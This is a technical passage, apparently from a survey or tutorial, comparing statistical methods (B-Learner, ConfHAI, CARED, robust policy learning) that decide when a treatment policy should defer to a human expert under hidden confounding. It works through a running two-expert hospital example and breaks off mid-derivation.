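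None of this protects against a hidden confounder. With enough of the informed expert's charts, the algorithm rules out treating no one, so no disagreement remains and it never abstains. The paper's additional safety check has the same problem. An existing baseline policy handles the cases where the algorithm abstains, and the combined policy is used only if held-out data show that it beats the baseline. In simulations with at least 1,000 records, this method found improvements more often than the alternatives did and approved a worse policy at most 5% of the time. With 500 records or fewer, a simpler method did better. But if the informed expert were the baseline, the check would approve treating everyone, because that policy's value, estimated from the charts, is 1.6, compared with 1.2 for hers.

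### How the B-Learner estimates the bounds

The bounds in Jesson and colleagues' paper are valid, meaning that they contain the true effect if Λ is large enough, but they are not sharp, because they don't require the weights to average to one. In the running example, the rule therefore defers at smaller values of Λ. The interval first includes zero at a Λ of about 4.4 for the informed expert's charts and 2 for the coin-flip expert's, instead of 9 and 3 with sharp bounds.

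*B-Learner* (Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues, 2023) estimates the sharp bounds instead. The previous section computed these bounds by hand for patients who all had the same chart. With dozens of covariates, few patients share a chart, so an analyst needs models to estimate the quantities the bounds depend on. Errors in those models carry over into the bounds. The B-Learner reduces the effect of these errors.

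For the upper bound on the CAPO under treatment, the first stage fits three models:

- the propensity score, ê(x)
- the outcome quantile at which the weights switch, q̂(x)
- the highest mean that untreated patients could have had with the drug, ρ̂(x).

An analyst could stop there and average the treated patients' mean with ρ̂(x), in proportion to their shares. Any error in ρ̂ would then go straight into the bound. The B-Learner instead computes a corrected outcome for each patient:

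A · Y + (1 − A) · ρ̂(X) + A · [(1 − ê(X)) / ê(X)] · (R − ρ̂(X))

A treated patient contributes her own outcome, and an untreated patient contributes the estimated upper limit. The last term corrects that estimate. R is what a single treated patient adds to the calculation of the limit:

R = Y/Λ + (1 − 1/Λ) · [q̂ + (1 + Λ) · max(Y − q̂, 0)]

If q̂ is right, R averages to the true limit among treated patients, so R − ρ̂ measures the model's error on average. The factor in front rescales this error from the treated group to the untreated one.

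For the informed expert's 100 charts at Λ = 4, the true limit is 1.9 and the quantile is 2, so R is 2 for treated patients who scored 2 and 1.5 for those who scored 0. If the first-stage model wrongly estimates the limit as 1.5, plugging in that estimate gives an upper bound of 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.55, which is too low. With the same estimate, the corrected outcomes are 2.5 for the 40 treated patients who scored 2, 0 for the 10 who scored 0, and 1.5 for the 50 untreated patients. These average 1.75, the correct upper bound.

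In the second stage, the analyst regresses the corrected outcomes on the covariates, and the fitted function is the estimated bound. Either stage can use any regression method, such as random forests or neural networks. To estimate the upper bound on the CATE, the analyst takes the corrected outcome for the upper bound under treatment, subtracts the corrected outcome for the lower bound without treatment, and regresses the difference on the covariates. The analyst also splits the data into several parts so that each patient's corrected outcome comes from models trained on other patients.

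Oprescu and colleagues prove that the remaining bias is at most of the order of

(error in ê) × (error in ρ̂) + (error in q̂)²

The first-stage models can converge fairly slowly because their small errors are multiplied together. If their errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), the final bound converges as fast as it would with the true first-stage functions. In the paper's simulation, a random-forest version performed about as well with estimated functions as with the true ones once it had more than a few hundred observations.

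A bad quantile estimate again makes the bounds too wide. In the example, a q̂ of 2.1 raises the upper bound from 1.75 to 1.79, and a q̂ of 1.9 raises it to 1.86. The bounds remain valid in large samples as long as either ê or ρ̂ is accurate. For most regression methods, however, the theorem guarantees validity only on average over patients. A deferral rule applies the interval to each patient separately, so bounds that are too wide for some patients and too narrow for others can still produce wrong recommendations. Oprescu and colleagues prove a stronger, pointwise result for a narrower class of second-stage regressions.

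### Withholding a covariate from the infant-health data

To test a deferral rule, researchers need to know which treatment was better for each person. Jesson and colleagues used a benchmark built from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomized trial that offered intensive child care and home visits to premature infants with low birth weight. The statistician Jennifer Hill created the benchmark in 2011. She dropped the children of nonwhite mothers from the treatment group only, which undid the randomization, and simulated both potential outcomes for every remaining child. The benchmark has 747 children, 139 of them treated, with 25 covariates each.

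Jesson and colleagues created a hidden confounder by withholding the mother's marital status at the child's birth from the models. About half of the mothers were married. Marital status is associated with treatment in these data, and it still affected the simulated outcomes. The researchers generated 1,000 versions of the dataset, each with 470 children for training, 202 for validation and 75 for testing.

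For each test child, the researchers found the value of Λ at which the interval first includes zero. A low value means that even weak confounding could reverse the recommendation, so they deferred those children first. They then measured the model's error rate on the remaining children as the share deferred grew.

The error rate fell as the share of deferred cases rose. Ranking children only by how much the networks disagreed reduced errors moderately. Ranking them only by sensitivity to hidden confounding also reduced errors, and ranking them by the combined interval reduced errors more than either alone. That is plausible because the dataset has so few treated children that sampling uncertainty is a large part of the problem. An older method that used kernel regression performed poorly with this many covariates.

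Oprescu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the B-Learner. Its neural-network version and Jesson and colleagues' method performed best, with almost identical results, so sharp bounds brought no visible gain. This is possibly because the test depends only on the order in which children are deferred. Looser bounds can widen every interval without changing that order much, as in the running example, where the coin-flip expert's patients come first under both sets of bounds.

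The experiment has a more basic limitation as a test of deferral because it counts errors only among the children the model kept, and nobody decides about the others. A falling error rate shows that the method can identify its less reliable recommendations. Whether the children would do better overall also depends on the expert's decisions. Ghoummaid and Shalit later added a simulated expert to the same data.

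Λ can be estimated from the data when the confounding comes from the model's own compression of the covariates. Many neural networks for treatment effects first reduce the covariates to a short summary, which can lose a measured confounder. *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) estimates how much confounding this causes by comparing the propensity score given the full covariates with the one given the summary. Policies that deferred based on the resulting bounds made fewer errors than policies that acted on the networks' point estimates. The method does not cover unrecorded confounders.

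### Using Λ to set the deferral rate

Raising Λ widens every interval, so it can add deferrals but never remove any. At Λ = 1, each interval shrinks to a point and the model decides nearly every case. As Λ grows without limit, the intervals approach the no-assumption ranges. These always include zero if both treatments share the same outcome scale, so the expert decides every case.

Oprescu and colleagues show how quickly this can happen in a study of 9,915 people. The treatment was eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, and the outcome was net financial wealth. Earlier analyses that assumed unconfoundedness had often found a strong positive effect. Most of the lower bounds were still positive at a Λ of about 1.2, but roughly half were negative at about 1.8, so the interval rule would have deferred the decision for about half of these people.

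Since nobody can verify Λ, Ghoummaid and Shalit suggest choosing it to get a desired deferral rate. A clinic whose doctors have time to review a fifth of all cases could raise Λ until a fifth of the intervals include zero. This is practical, but Λ then reflects the clinic's staffing rather than a belief about the confounding. If the clinic chooses Λ = 1.3 to fit its doctors' workload and the true value is 4, the model will recommend treatments in cases where the data cannot determine which is better.

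A simulation by Jesson and colleagues suggests that setting Λ too low is a worse mistake than setting it too high. They measured error as the squared gap between a policy's value and the best achievable value, multiplied by 100, and left uncertain cases untreated by default. When the true Λ was about 4.5, a policy using 1.6 had an average error of 3.99, compared with 0.13 for one using the correct value. When the true Λ was 1.6, a policy using 4.5 had an average error of 0.38, compared with 0.07 for one using the correct value. A different default or a poor expert could change this comparison, because the harm from too much caution depends on what happens to the uncertain cases.

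### The rule applied to the two experts

At Λ = 4, the rule makes the wrong choice for both experts in the running example.

| Expert | CATE interval | Decision | Mean outcome | Mean outcome of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.125 to 1.25 | Treat everyone | 1.0 | 1.2 (defer) |
| Coin-flip | −0.0625 to 1.0625 | Defer | 0.75 | 1.0 (treat everyone) |

With the informed expert, the rule loses 0.2 per patient even though Λ = 4 is the correct value for her.

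More data can make the result worse. With 100 of the informed expert's charts, two standard deviations of the estimated lower bound are about 0.4. An interval with that margin will typically include zero, so the model defers and patients average 1.2. With 10,000 charts, the margin is about 0.04 and the interval lies above zero, so the model treats everyone and patients average 1.0.

Changing Λ does not help either. Suppose a hospital has two wards of equal size, one with the informed expert and the other with the coin-flip expert, and the charts record the ward.

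| Λ | Patients deferred | Mean outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | None | 1.0 |
| From 3 to just under 9 | The coin-flip expert's ward | 0.875 |
| 9 or more | Both wards | 0.975 |
| No value of Λ | The informed expert's ward | 1.1 |

If the hospital can defer half of its patients, the rule defers the wrong half, and deferring no one would be better. The rule ranks patients in this order because the informed expert's skill inflates the drug's apparent effect. The better she is at matching treatments to patients, the higher Λ has to be before the model defers to her.

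This happens because the formula contains four CAPO bounds and nothing about the expert's results. Ghoummaid and Shalit likewise criticize the rule for not learning the expert's strengths and weaknesses. The omission matters less for some other forms of deferral that Jesson and colleagues include, such as a further test or a new study, because the previous doctor's average outcome is little help in predicting what those will achieve. But if the case goes back to the same doctor, the rule leaves out her average outcome, which is the one quantity the charts do identify.

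At Λ = 4, each expert's average falls inside the range for treating everyone in that expert's ward, so reaching a decision with a policy that takes the expert into account still requires a way to compare a known number with a range.

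## ConfHAI: choosing the policy with the best worst case

One way to compare a known number with a range is to use the worst end of the range. At Λ = 4, treating everyone in the informed expert's hospital is worth between 1.0 and 1.75. A cautious analyst would count it as 1.0 and leave the patients to the expert, who averages 1.2. ConfHAI applies this principle to deferral. It builds on an older method that chooses between treatments without the option of deferring to an expert. Gao and Yin posted ConfHAI as a preprint in 2023 and presented it at the AI conference AAAI in 2025.

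### Improving on a baseline in the worst case

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, start with a baseline policy, usually the current standard of care. They look for a policy that would improve on it whatever the hidden confounder did within the limit Λ. With higher outcomes better, their estimate of the improvement is the sum, over the treatments a, of

[ Σ Wᵢ · Yᵢ · (π(a | Xᵢ) − b(a | Xᵢ)) ] ÷ Σ Wᵢ

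where both sums run over the patients who got treatment a. Here π(a | x) is the probability that the new policy picks a, and b(a | x) is the probability that the baseline picks it. The weight Wᵢ is the inverse of the probability that patient i would get the treatment she got. As before, it can lie anywhere from 1.25 to 5 if the estimated propensity is 0.5 and Λ = 4. For each candidate policy, Kallus and Zhou find the permitted weights that make the improvement smallest. They then choose the policy whose smallest improvement is largest.

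Where the new policy and the baseline agree, the difference in brackets is zero and the weights have no effect, so a policy is exposed to risk only where it differs from the baseline. Under worst-case weights, the baseline affects which policy is chosen, whereas without hidden confounding a different baseline would shift every policy's score by the same amount.

Suppose the baseline is to treat no one. In the worst case for the drug, the ten treated patients in the informed expert's charts who scored 0 each get a weight of 5, and the forty who scored 2 each get 1.25, so the mean score is 100/100 = 1.0. In the best case for withholding it, the forty untreated patients who scored 1 each get a weight of 5, and the ten who scored 0 each get 1.25, so the mean is 200/212.5 = 0.94. Treating everyone therefore improves on the baseline by at least 0.06, and the method selects that policy.

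In the coin-flip expert's charts, the corresponding means are 0.4 and 0.8. Treating everyone might therefore lose 0.4, so the method keeps the baseline, even though the drug would raise the average from 0.5 to 1.0. If the baseline had been to treat everyone, the method would have kept that policy, which is the right one.

Kallus and Zhou tested the method on hormone replacement therapy, a well-known case of misleading records. Observational data had suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40 to 50%, but the Women's Health Initiative trial stopped its hormone arm early because the disease was more common there. They trained policies on 48,458 women from the initiative's observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women from its trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, plus an artificial bonus for treatment that represented relief from menopausal symptoms.

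When the bonus was worth 0.7 to 1 point of blood pressure, policies that assumed unconfoundedness did worse than treating no one, while the robust policy did better at moderate values of Λ. With a smaller bonus, the robust policy mostly kept to the baseline, which avoided harm. With a larger bonus, nearly every woman benefited from treatment, and the robust policy was too cautious.

Kallus and Zhou also propose a way to check how a policy performs if Λ is wrong. An analyst trains one policy at each of several values of Λ and computes each policy's worst case at the other values. In the hormone data, a policy trained at 1.05 could do harm if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2. One trained at 1.14 was safe up to 1.2 and lost little if the confounding was weaker.

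### Sharp bounds and better estimators

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, compare Kallus and Zhou's aim of maximising the worst-case improvement over a baseline with the simpler aim of maximising the worst-case value. When the baseline is to treat no one, maximising worst-case improvement leads to treatment only if the lower bound for treatment exceeds the upper bound for no treatment. Maximising worst-case value requires only that it exceed the lower bound for no treatment. In the coin-flip expert's charts, the sharp lower bounds are 0.625 with the drug and 0.3125 without it, so a policy based on worst-case value treats everyone. A policy based on worst-case improvement treats no one, because 0.625 is below the upper bound without the drug, 0.6875.

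Neither aim is always better. Jin and colleagues simulated 2,000 records with a true Λ of about 4.5. Policies based on worst-case improvement had higher average outcomes than those based on worst-case value when the assumed Λ was too low, but lower ones when it was too high.

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) maximizes worst-case value. The paper describes this as equivalent to maximizing worst-case improvement over the baseline, but the coin-flip expert's charts are a counterexample. The equivalence holds only for the paper's looser bound on improvement, which subtracts the baseline's best case from the new policy's worst case even for patients whom both would treat alike.

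Both groups estimate the bounds with corrected outcomes similar to the B-Learner's. Each patient gets one corrected score per treatment, and a policy's worst-case value is the average of the scores for the treatments it picks. The analyst can therefore find the best policy with ordinary software for decision trees or neural networks, without searching for the worst weights. The first-stage models can also be less accurate. Kallus and Zhou's method needs propensity estimates whose error shrinks as fast as 1/√n, which generally requires a correctly specified parametric model. For Jin and colleagues' method, errors that shrink faster than n^(−1/4) are enough.

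Kallus and Zhou proved that their range for the regret (the improvement with its sign reversed) is sharp. Hess and colleagues repeat this claim, but Jin and colleagues call the bound loose. The running example supports Jin and colleagues. Kallus and Zhou's proof allows all the weights for a treatment to be rescaled by a common factor, so it covers some populations that the marginal sensitivity model rules out. As a result, their method gives a lower bound of 0.4 for treating everyone in the coin-flip expert's charts, while the sharp lower bound is 0.625.

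In their simulations, Hess and colleagues gave every robust method the correct Λ. The figures are average improvements over a policy that assigns treatment at random.

| True Λ | Doubly robust method that assumes no confounding | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The new method performed worst of the three under weak confounding. Its advantage under stronger confounding comes partly from better estimation and partly from its different aim, since a method that maximizes improvement over a random policy falls back on that policy under uncertainty.

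Two applications by Jin and colleagues show how much the recommendations can change, though not which recommendations were right. In a job training study with 9,223 applicants, a policy that assumed unconfoundedness would have trained nearly everyone, while the robust policies concentrated on people with more education and lower past earnings as Λ grew. For Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor children, the ordinary policy enrolled nobody, while the robust one gave priority to children from poorer families with less educated mothers. Guarding against confounding therefore does not always mean treating fewer people.

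Jin and colleagues also consider policies that let some people decide for themselves whether to take part. People may know things about their own prospects that aren't in the data, so letting them choose is much like deferring to an expert.

### Adding the expert

ConfHAI learns two functions together. The router, φ(x), is the probability of sending a patient with covariates x to the expert, and the policy, π(a | x), chooses the treatment for everyone else. With higher outcomes better, Gao and Yin score a pair of functions by the mean of

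φ(Xᵢ) · (Yᵢ − C(Xᵢ))

over all charts, where C(x) is the cost of the expert's time, plus the sum over the treatments a of

[ Σ Wᵢ · Yᵢ · ((1 − φ(Xᵢ)) · π(a | Xᵢ) − b(a | Xᵢ)) ] ÷ Σ Wᵢ

Only the second part contains weights. It is Kallus and Zhou's formula, except that the policy counts only to the extent that the router does not ask the expert. ConfHAI looks for the router and policy with the highest score under the least favourable weights.

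Those weights are fairly easy to find. Raising one patient's weight pulls the weighted mean towards that patient's term, so in the worst case each weight is always at one of its limits. For each treatment, the algorithm multiplies every patient's outcome by the factor that follows it in the formula and sorts the results. It sets all the weights to their lower limits, then raises them to their upper limits one at a time, starting with the smallest result, until the mean stops falling. For the informed expert's treated patients and a policy of treating everyone, the mean starts at 1.6 and falls to 1.0 as the algorithm raises the weights of the ten patients who scored 0. Raising the weight of a patient who scored 2 would raise the mean again, so the search ends there.

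The algorithm then holds these weights fixed and takes a gradient step, which slightly adjusts the parameters of the router and the policy to raise the score. The adjusted router and policy have a different worst case, so the algorithm sorts the patients again and repeats the process. Gao and Yin use logistic functions for both the router and the policy.

This procedure can converge to a pair that is only locally best. Kallus and Zhou use the same kind of search. In their simulation, they started it from 15 random points and returned the baseline if even the best result had a negative worst-case improvement.

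### How the choice of baseline changes the decision

All patients in the running example have the same covariates, so ConfHAI only has to compare three options: asking the expert about everyone, treating everyone and treating no one. The table shows each option's worst-case improvement at Λ = 4 when asking is free.

| Expert | Baseline | Ask | Treat everyone | Treat no one | True mean outcome of the decision |
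|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Treat no one | **0.26** | 0.06 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Informed | The expert | **0** | −0.20 | −0.70 | 1.2 |
| Informed | Treat everyone | −0.68 | **0** | −1.38 | 1.0 |
| Coin-flip | Treat no one | −0.05 | −0.40 | **0** | 0.5 |
| Coin-flip | The expert | **0** | −0.35 | −0.55 | 0.75 |
| Coin-flip | Treat everyone | −0.85 | **0** | −1.40 | 1.0 |

In the first row, for example, asking the expert is worth 1.2 and treating no one is worth at most 0.94, so asking gains at least 0.26. ConfHAI rightly defers to the informed expert, whereas the rule based on CATE intervals treated everyone.

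With the coin-flip expert, the decision depends on the baseline. The expert's mean outcome is 0.75. Treating no one could yield a mean outcome as high as 0.8 if the untreated patients who scored 1 are weighted four times as heavily as those who scored 0.

When ConfHAI measures policies against treating no one, asking the expert might therefore lose 0.05, so it treats no one, even though that is the worst of the three options. When it measures them against asking the expert, treating everyone might lose 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35, so it defers to the expert and patients average 0.75.

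No baseline in the table leads to the best decision for both experts. Using the expert as the baseline is the same as maximizing worst-case value, because the expert's mean is a known number and subtracting it lowers every option's score equally. Gao and Yin compare the options this way in their worked example, but in their experiments the baseline is to treat no one.

The 0.5 is partly due to the loose weights. With sharp bounds, treating no one in the coin-flip expert's hospital is worth at most 0.6875, so asking the expert would gain at least 0.06 and ConfHAI would defer. That would still fall short of the 1.0 from treating everyone. ConfHAI would choose to treat everyone only if Λ were below 2 with sharp bounds, or below about 1.7 with its own bounds.

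### The improvement guarantee

Gao and Yin prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true improvement over the baseline is no smaller than the computed worst case minus a margin for sampling error. The theorem has four conditions:

- Λ is large enough for the true weights to lie within the limits.
- Outcomes and the cost of asking are bounded.
- Whatever the expert saw, every patient had at least a probability ν of getting each treatment.
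- The router and the policy come from classes of limited complexity, such as logistic functions.

If the baseline is one of the policies the algorithm can choose, the best computed improvement is never negative, because the algorithm can always return the baseline and ask no one. A similar result holds for improvement over the expert. Gao and Yin suggest computing both worst-case improvements after training. If both are positive and the sample is large enough, the combined system beats both the expert alone and the baseline alone.

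The guarantee holds in both hospitals with identical charts. Deferring to the informed expert has a computed gain of 0.26 over treating no one. The true gain is 0.7 in her hospital and 0.4 in the second, where the doctors flip coins. But treating everyone in the second hospital would have gained 0.8. The theorem limits harm relative to the baseline but does not guarantee the best available decision.

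The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but it starts out very large. One of its terms is

(3B + 3c + (5B + 1)/ν²) · √(2 · log(8m/δ) / n)

where B is the largest possible size of an outcome, c the highest cost of asking and m the number of treatments. In the running example B = 2, c = 0, m = 2 and ν = 0.2. At 95% confidence, this term alone exceeds the computed gain of 0.26 until the hospital has about 14 million charts. The theorem shows that the sampling error eventually vanishes, but few hospitals could use it to certify a policy.

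### Choosing among several experts

The basic version of ConfHAI sends a deferred case to an expert picked at random. A second version, ConfHAIPerson, gives each expert a separate Λ, and its router can choose which expert gets the case. It estimates the value of sending patients to a given expert by dividing each of that expert's recorded outcomes by the probability that such a patient saw that expert in the past. This works only if unrecorded facts did not influence which expert saw which patient. Otherwise, an expert who gets the hardest cases would look worse than she is.

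Suppose a hospital had randomly assigned each patient to either the informed expert or the coin-flip expert. Asking an expert at random gives an average of 0.975, slightly less than treating everyone. ConfHAIPerson can send every patient to the informed expert, which gives an average of 1.2.

Giving each expert a separate Λ helps even if patients cannot change experts. In the hospital with one ward for each expert, we can apply the method to each ward separately, using that ward's expert as the baseline. With a single Λ below about 1.7, the model treats everyone and patients average 1.0. Between 1.7 and 2.7, it defers only to the coin-flip expert and the average is 0.875. Above 2.7, it defers to both and the average is 0.975. With the correct values, 4 for the informed expert and 1 for the coin-flip expert, it defers only to the informed expert, which gives the best possible average of 1.1.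 The charts do not contain these values, so the hospital would have to know from another source which expert relies on unrecorded facts.

### Tests with simulated and real experts

Gao and Yin simulated the experts in three of their four datasets. The first was entirely synthetic, with five covariates, a hidden confounder that indicated whether the treatment would help the patient, and no penalty for asking an expert. The simulated experts had a log Λ of 2.5, or a Λ of about 12. If a patient's covariates implied a 50% chance of treatment, she got it 92% of the time when it would help and 8% of the time when it would not.

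The researchers varied the assumed log Λ from 0.01 to 4. At low values, all the methods performed about equally. Near the correct value, ConfHAI did better than the experts alone. Kallus and Zhou's method, which cannot defer, almost never matched the experts, whatever the assumed value. Ghoummaid and Shalit later used this benchmark to test their method.

In a variant, the three experts had log Λ values of 1, 2.5 and 4, and ConfHAIPerson improved on ConfHAI by choosing among them. These simulations favour deferral because the expert's hidden information is the answer itself, so a higher Λ makes an expert more skilled. Among real doctors, Λ measures only how strongly unrecorded facts influenced the choice of treatment, and a doctor who consistently misread those facts could have the same Λ as an excellent one.

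The lending experiment used 10,459 real applications for home equity credit, with simulated loan officers and payoffs. Approving a good applicant earned 2 on average, approving a bad one lost 2, and refusing earned 0. The stroke experiment used patients from the International Stroke Trial, of whom 2,430 had received aspirin with heparin and 4,858 aspirin alone. Because each patient had received only one treatment, Gao and Yin used random forests to generate both potential outcomes. They also simulated the physicians' choices. Both experiments had three experts, two with a log Λ of 0.1 and one with a log Λ of 1, and a penalty of 0.1 for each case referred to an expert.

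With the correct values of Λ, the two versions of ConfHAI performed best on both datasets, and ConfHAIPerson was clearly the better of the two. When the assumed values were too high, the gains were smaller but remained positive. Methods that assumed unconfoundedness improved on the baseline for lending but not consistently for stroke.

The fourth dataset had real human decisions, from five annotators who had labelled sentences from scientific papers as scientific or not. Gao and Yin treated each label as a choice between two actions, such as sharing a paper or ignoring it. The average reward was 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. To create confounding, they deleted the 20% of cases with the worst outcomes under one action and the 20% with the best outcomes under the other. ConfHAI and ConfHAIPerson did best over a wide range of Λ.

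This is the strongest evidence that the method does not depend on experts behaving exactly as the sensitivity model's worst case assumes. However, the payoffs and the confounding were artificial. Deleting cases by outcome can also distort the annotators' recorded average, which in ordinary records is a sound estimate of the value of asking them.

### Unstable weights and unused charts

Like other methods based on inverse propensity weights, ConfHAI evaluates a policy using only the patients who got the treatment the policy would choose. When it evaluates a policy of treating everyone in the informed expert's hospital, the 50 untreated patients contribute nothing to the estimate. Only a policy that disagrees with the expert could improve on her decisions, but the more often it disagrees, the fewer charts remain to evaluate it.

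The worst-case weights make the estimate depend on even fewer patients. Of the informed expert's 50 treated patients, the ten who scored 0 carry half of the total weight at Λ = 4. By chance, about one sample in ten has six or fewer such patients. With six, the worst case for treating everyone would rise from 1.0 to 1.29, but the expert's recorded mean would rise only to 1.28, so ConfHAI would stop deferring to her.

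Hess and colleagues identify another source of instability in Kallus and Zhou's search, which ConfHAI shares. A single cut in the sorted list determines which patients get high weights and which get low ones, so a small error in a few propensities can move the cut and change the weights of many other patients.

Their results on the infant-health benchmark suggest that the weighting itself can be the problem. At Λ = 1, a robust method makes no allowance for hidden confounding, so too much caution about it cannot explain poor performance. Yet at that setting Kallus and Zhou's method improved on a random policy by only 0.02, compared with 2.19 for an ordinary doubly robust method and 2.42 for Hess and colleagues' method. In a further simulation with a true Λ of 5, Kallus and Zhou's method fell back on its baseline as the number of treatments grew and the propensities became harder to estimate,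 while Hess and colleagues' method remained stable.

Corrected scores partly address this because they use a model of outcomes to include patients who got a different treatment. Neither of the 2025 papers tests such scores with a router that can send patients to an expert. Gao and Yin list sharper bounds as future work. These would narrow the worst case, but the decision would still depend on the baseline and on Λ.

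## CARED: assigning a cost to each action and to deferral

ConfHAI evaluates a treatment using only the charts of patients who got it. CARED (Causal Action Recommendation with Expert Deferral), which Ghoummaid and Shalit presented at NeurIPS in 2024, uses every chart to evaluate every option. It starts with the B-Learner's estimates of sharp bounds on both CAPOs. It then uses these bounds and each chart's recorded outcome to assign the chart separate costs for treating, not treating and asking the expert. Choosing among the options becomes a three-class classification problem.

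### Deferral as an extra class

The classification part comes from *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020). The paper treats deferring to an expert as an extra label, K+1, alongside the K labels the model can assign. Each option i has a cost c(i) in each training case. In the simplest version, a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0, so deferring costs 0 if the expert labelled that case correctly.

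The aim is a rule with the lowest average cost, but minimizing that average directly is hard. A slight change to the model's parameters usually leaves every decision as it was and occasionally flips one, so the average cost moves in jumps and gives a training algorithm no slope to follow. Mozannar and Sontag therefore minimize a smooth substitute, known as a surrogate loss. The model computes a score for each option, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ(x) that add up to one. The loss for a single case is

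− Σ (max c − c(i)) · log pᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over all the options and max c is the highest cost in that case. The difference in brackets is the option's weight. It is zero for the most expensive option and grows as the option gets cheaper, so the model lowers its loss by giving cheap options a high probability. The loss is convex in the scores. If the scores are linear functions of the covariates, training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, as it can with ConfHAI.

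With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the probabilities that minimize the loss are proportional to the average weights at x:

pᵢ(x) = E[max c − c(i) | X=x] ÷ (the sum of this quantity over all options)

Because max c is the same for every option, the most probable option has the lowest expected cost. Statisticians call a surrogate with this property consistent. Suppose that, for a certain kind of post, the model's best guess between two labels is right 70% of the time and a moderator is right 80% of the time. The average weights are 0.7 and 0.3 for the two labels and 0.8 for deferral. Dividing by their total of 1.8 gives probabilities of 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, so the model defers. The moderator may use information that the model lacks, but the loss depends only on how often she is right about such posts.

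Mozannar and Sontag compared their loss with an older one that lacks this property. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and simulated experts who recognized some classes perfectly and guessed at the rest. With an expert who knew five classes, the team of model and expert was right 93.4% of the time under their loss and 90.4% under the older one, which produced a model that almost never deferred. Training had pushed the model's own loss towards zero while the penalty for an expert's mistake stayed fixed, so acting always ended up with the lower loss.

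Consistency is less useful when the model is simple. In another simulation, the expert made the best possible decisions for one of two groups, and the model could only draw straight boundaries. The consistent loss did no better than training two separate models, one to label cases and one to predict when the expert would be right. A modified loss, which is not consistent, did about 6.4 percentage points better. It leaves out the true label wherever the expert was right, so training can focus on the cases the expert got wrong.

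Later work made this weakness precise using realizable H-consistency, the property that minimizing the loss finds a model with no errors whenever the chosen class contains one. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) reports that Mozannar and Sontag's loss lacks this property, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reports the same of its extensions to several experts. Other losses could replace it, since *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) describes a family of consistent losses for arbitrary costs. CARED keeps the original loss, and its experiments use it with a logistic policy, which is a limited class of this kind.

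### The three costs

Treatment records contain no correct label, so Ghoummaid and Shalit build the costs from the CAPO bounds. The costs of the two actions are

- treating: C(x,1) = Y⁺(x,0) − Y⁻(x,1)
- not treating: C(x,0) = Y⁺(x,1) − Y⁻(x,0).

The cost of each action is its worst-case regret, the most that patients with covariates x could lose on average by getting that action instead of the other one. If the cost is negative, the action is better even in the worst case. The rule based on CATE intervals acts only when one of the two costs is negative and otherwise defers.

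The cost of deferring compares the recorded outcome y with what the other treatment might have achieved. It comes in two versions:

| What the expert did | Conservative cost of deferring | Optimistic cost of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Treated the patient | Y⁻(x,0) − y | Y⁺(x,0) − y |
| Did not treat the patient | Y⁻(x,1) − y | Y⁺(x,1) − y |

The conservative version assumes that the treatment the expert passed over would have done as badly as the bounds allow. This makes her decision look good, so the policy defers more. The optimistic version assumes that the other treatment would have done as well as the bounds allow, and the policy defers less. (The optimism is about the model's estimates, not about the expert.)

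The paper illustrates the costs with a patient whose outcome would be 2 without treatment and 6 with it. The estimated ranges are 1 to 4 without treatment and 5 to 9 with it.

| What the expert did | Treat | Don't treat | Defer, conservative | Defer, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated (outcome 6) | −1 | 8 | −5 | −2 |
| Did not treat (outcome 2) | −1 | 8 | 3 | 7 |

Deferring has the lowest cost if the expert treated this patient, and treating has the lowest cost if she did not, so the patient gets the treatment either way. The same happens in an example where the ranges overlap (1 to 5 and 4 to 9) and the outcome with treatment is only 4.5. Treating then has a cost of 1, while deferring has a cost of −3.5 or 0.5 if the expert treated the patient and 2 or 7 if she did not.

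### From charts to a policy

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose Λ and estimate the upper and lower CAPO bounds under both treatments for every chart.
2. Compute the three costs for every chart.
3. Subtract each cost from the highest of the three to get the weights.
4. Fit a policy that minimizes the average surrogate loss.

For a new patient, the policy needs only the covariates. It computes three scores and picks the option with the highest.

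In the informed expert's hospital at Λ = 4, the value of treating everyone lies between 1.0 and 1.75, and the value of treating no one lies between 0.5 and 0.875. Treating therefore costs 0.875 − 1.0 = −0.125 and not treating costs 1.75 − 0.5 = 1.25 for every patient. Only the cost of deferring varies from chart to chart. These are the conservative figures:

| Charts | Treatment and score | Cost of deferring | Weight on treating | Weight on deferring |
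|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Treated, 2 | −1.5 | 1.375 | 2.75 |
| 10 | Treated, 0 | 0.5 | 1.375 | 0.75 |
| 10 | Untreated, 0 | 1.0 | 1.375 | 0.25 |
| 40 | Untreated, 1 | 0 | 1.375 | 1.25 |

Not treating always has the highest cost, so its weight is zero. The average weight is 1.7 on deferring and 1.375 on treating. The best policy therefore gives deferral a probability of 1.7 / (1.7 + 1.375), or 55%, and treatment 45%. The policy picks the more probable option, so it sends every patient to the expert, which is the right decision.

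The weight on deferring ranges from 0.25 to 2.75 among patients whom the policy cannot tell apart. This spread makes the average unreliable when there are few charts, though the noise averages out when there are enough. Li and colleagues raise the small-sample problem as an objection, and it motivates their own method.

### What the policy does with unlimited data

At any x, the expert treats a share e(x) of patients. Averaging the conservative cost of deferring over treated and untreated patients gives

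e(x) · Y⁻(x,0) + (1 − e(x)) · Y⁻(x,1) − E[Y | X=x]

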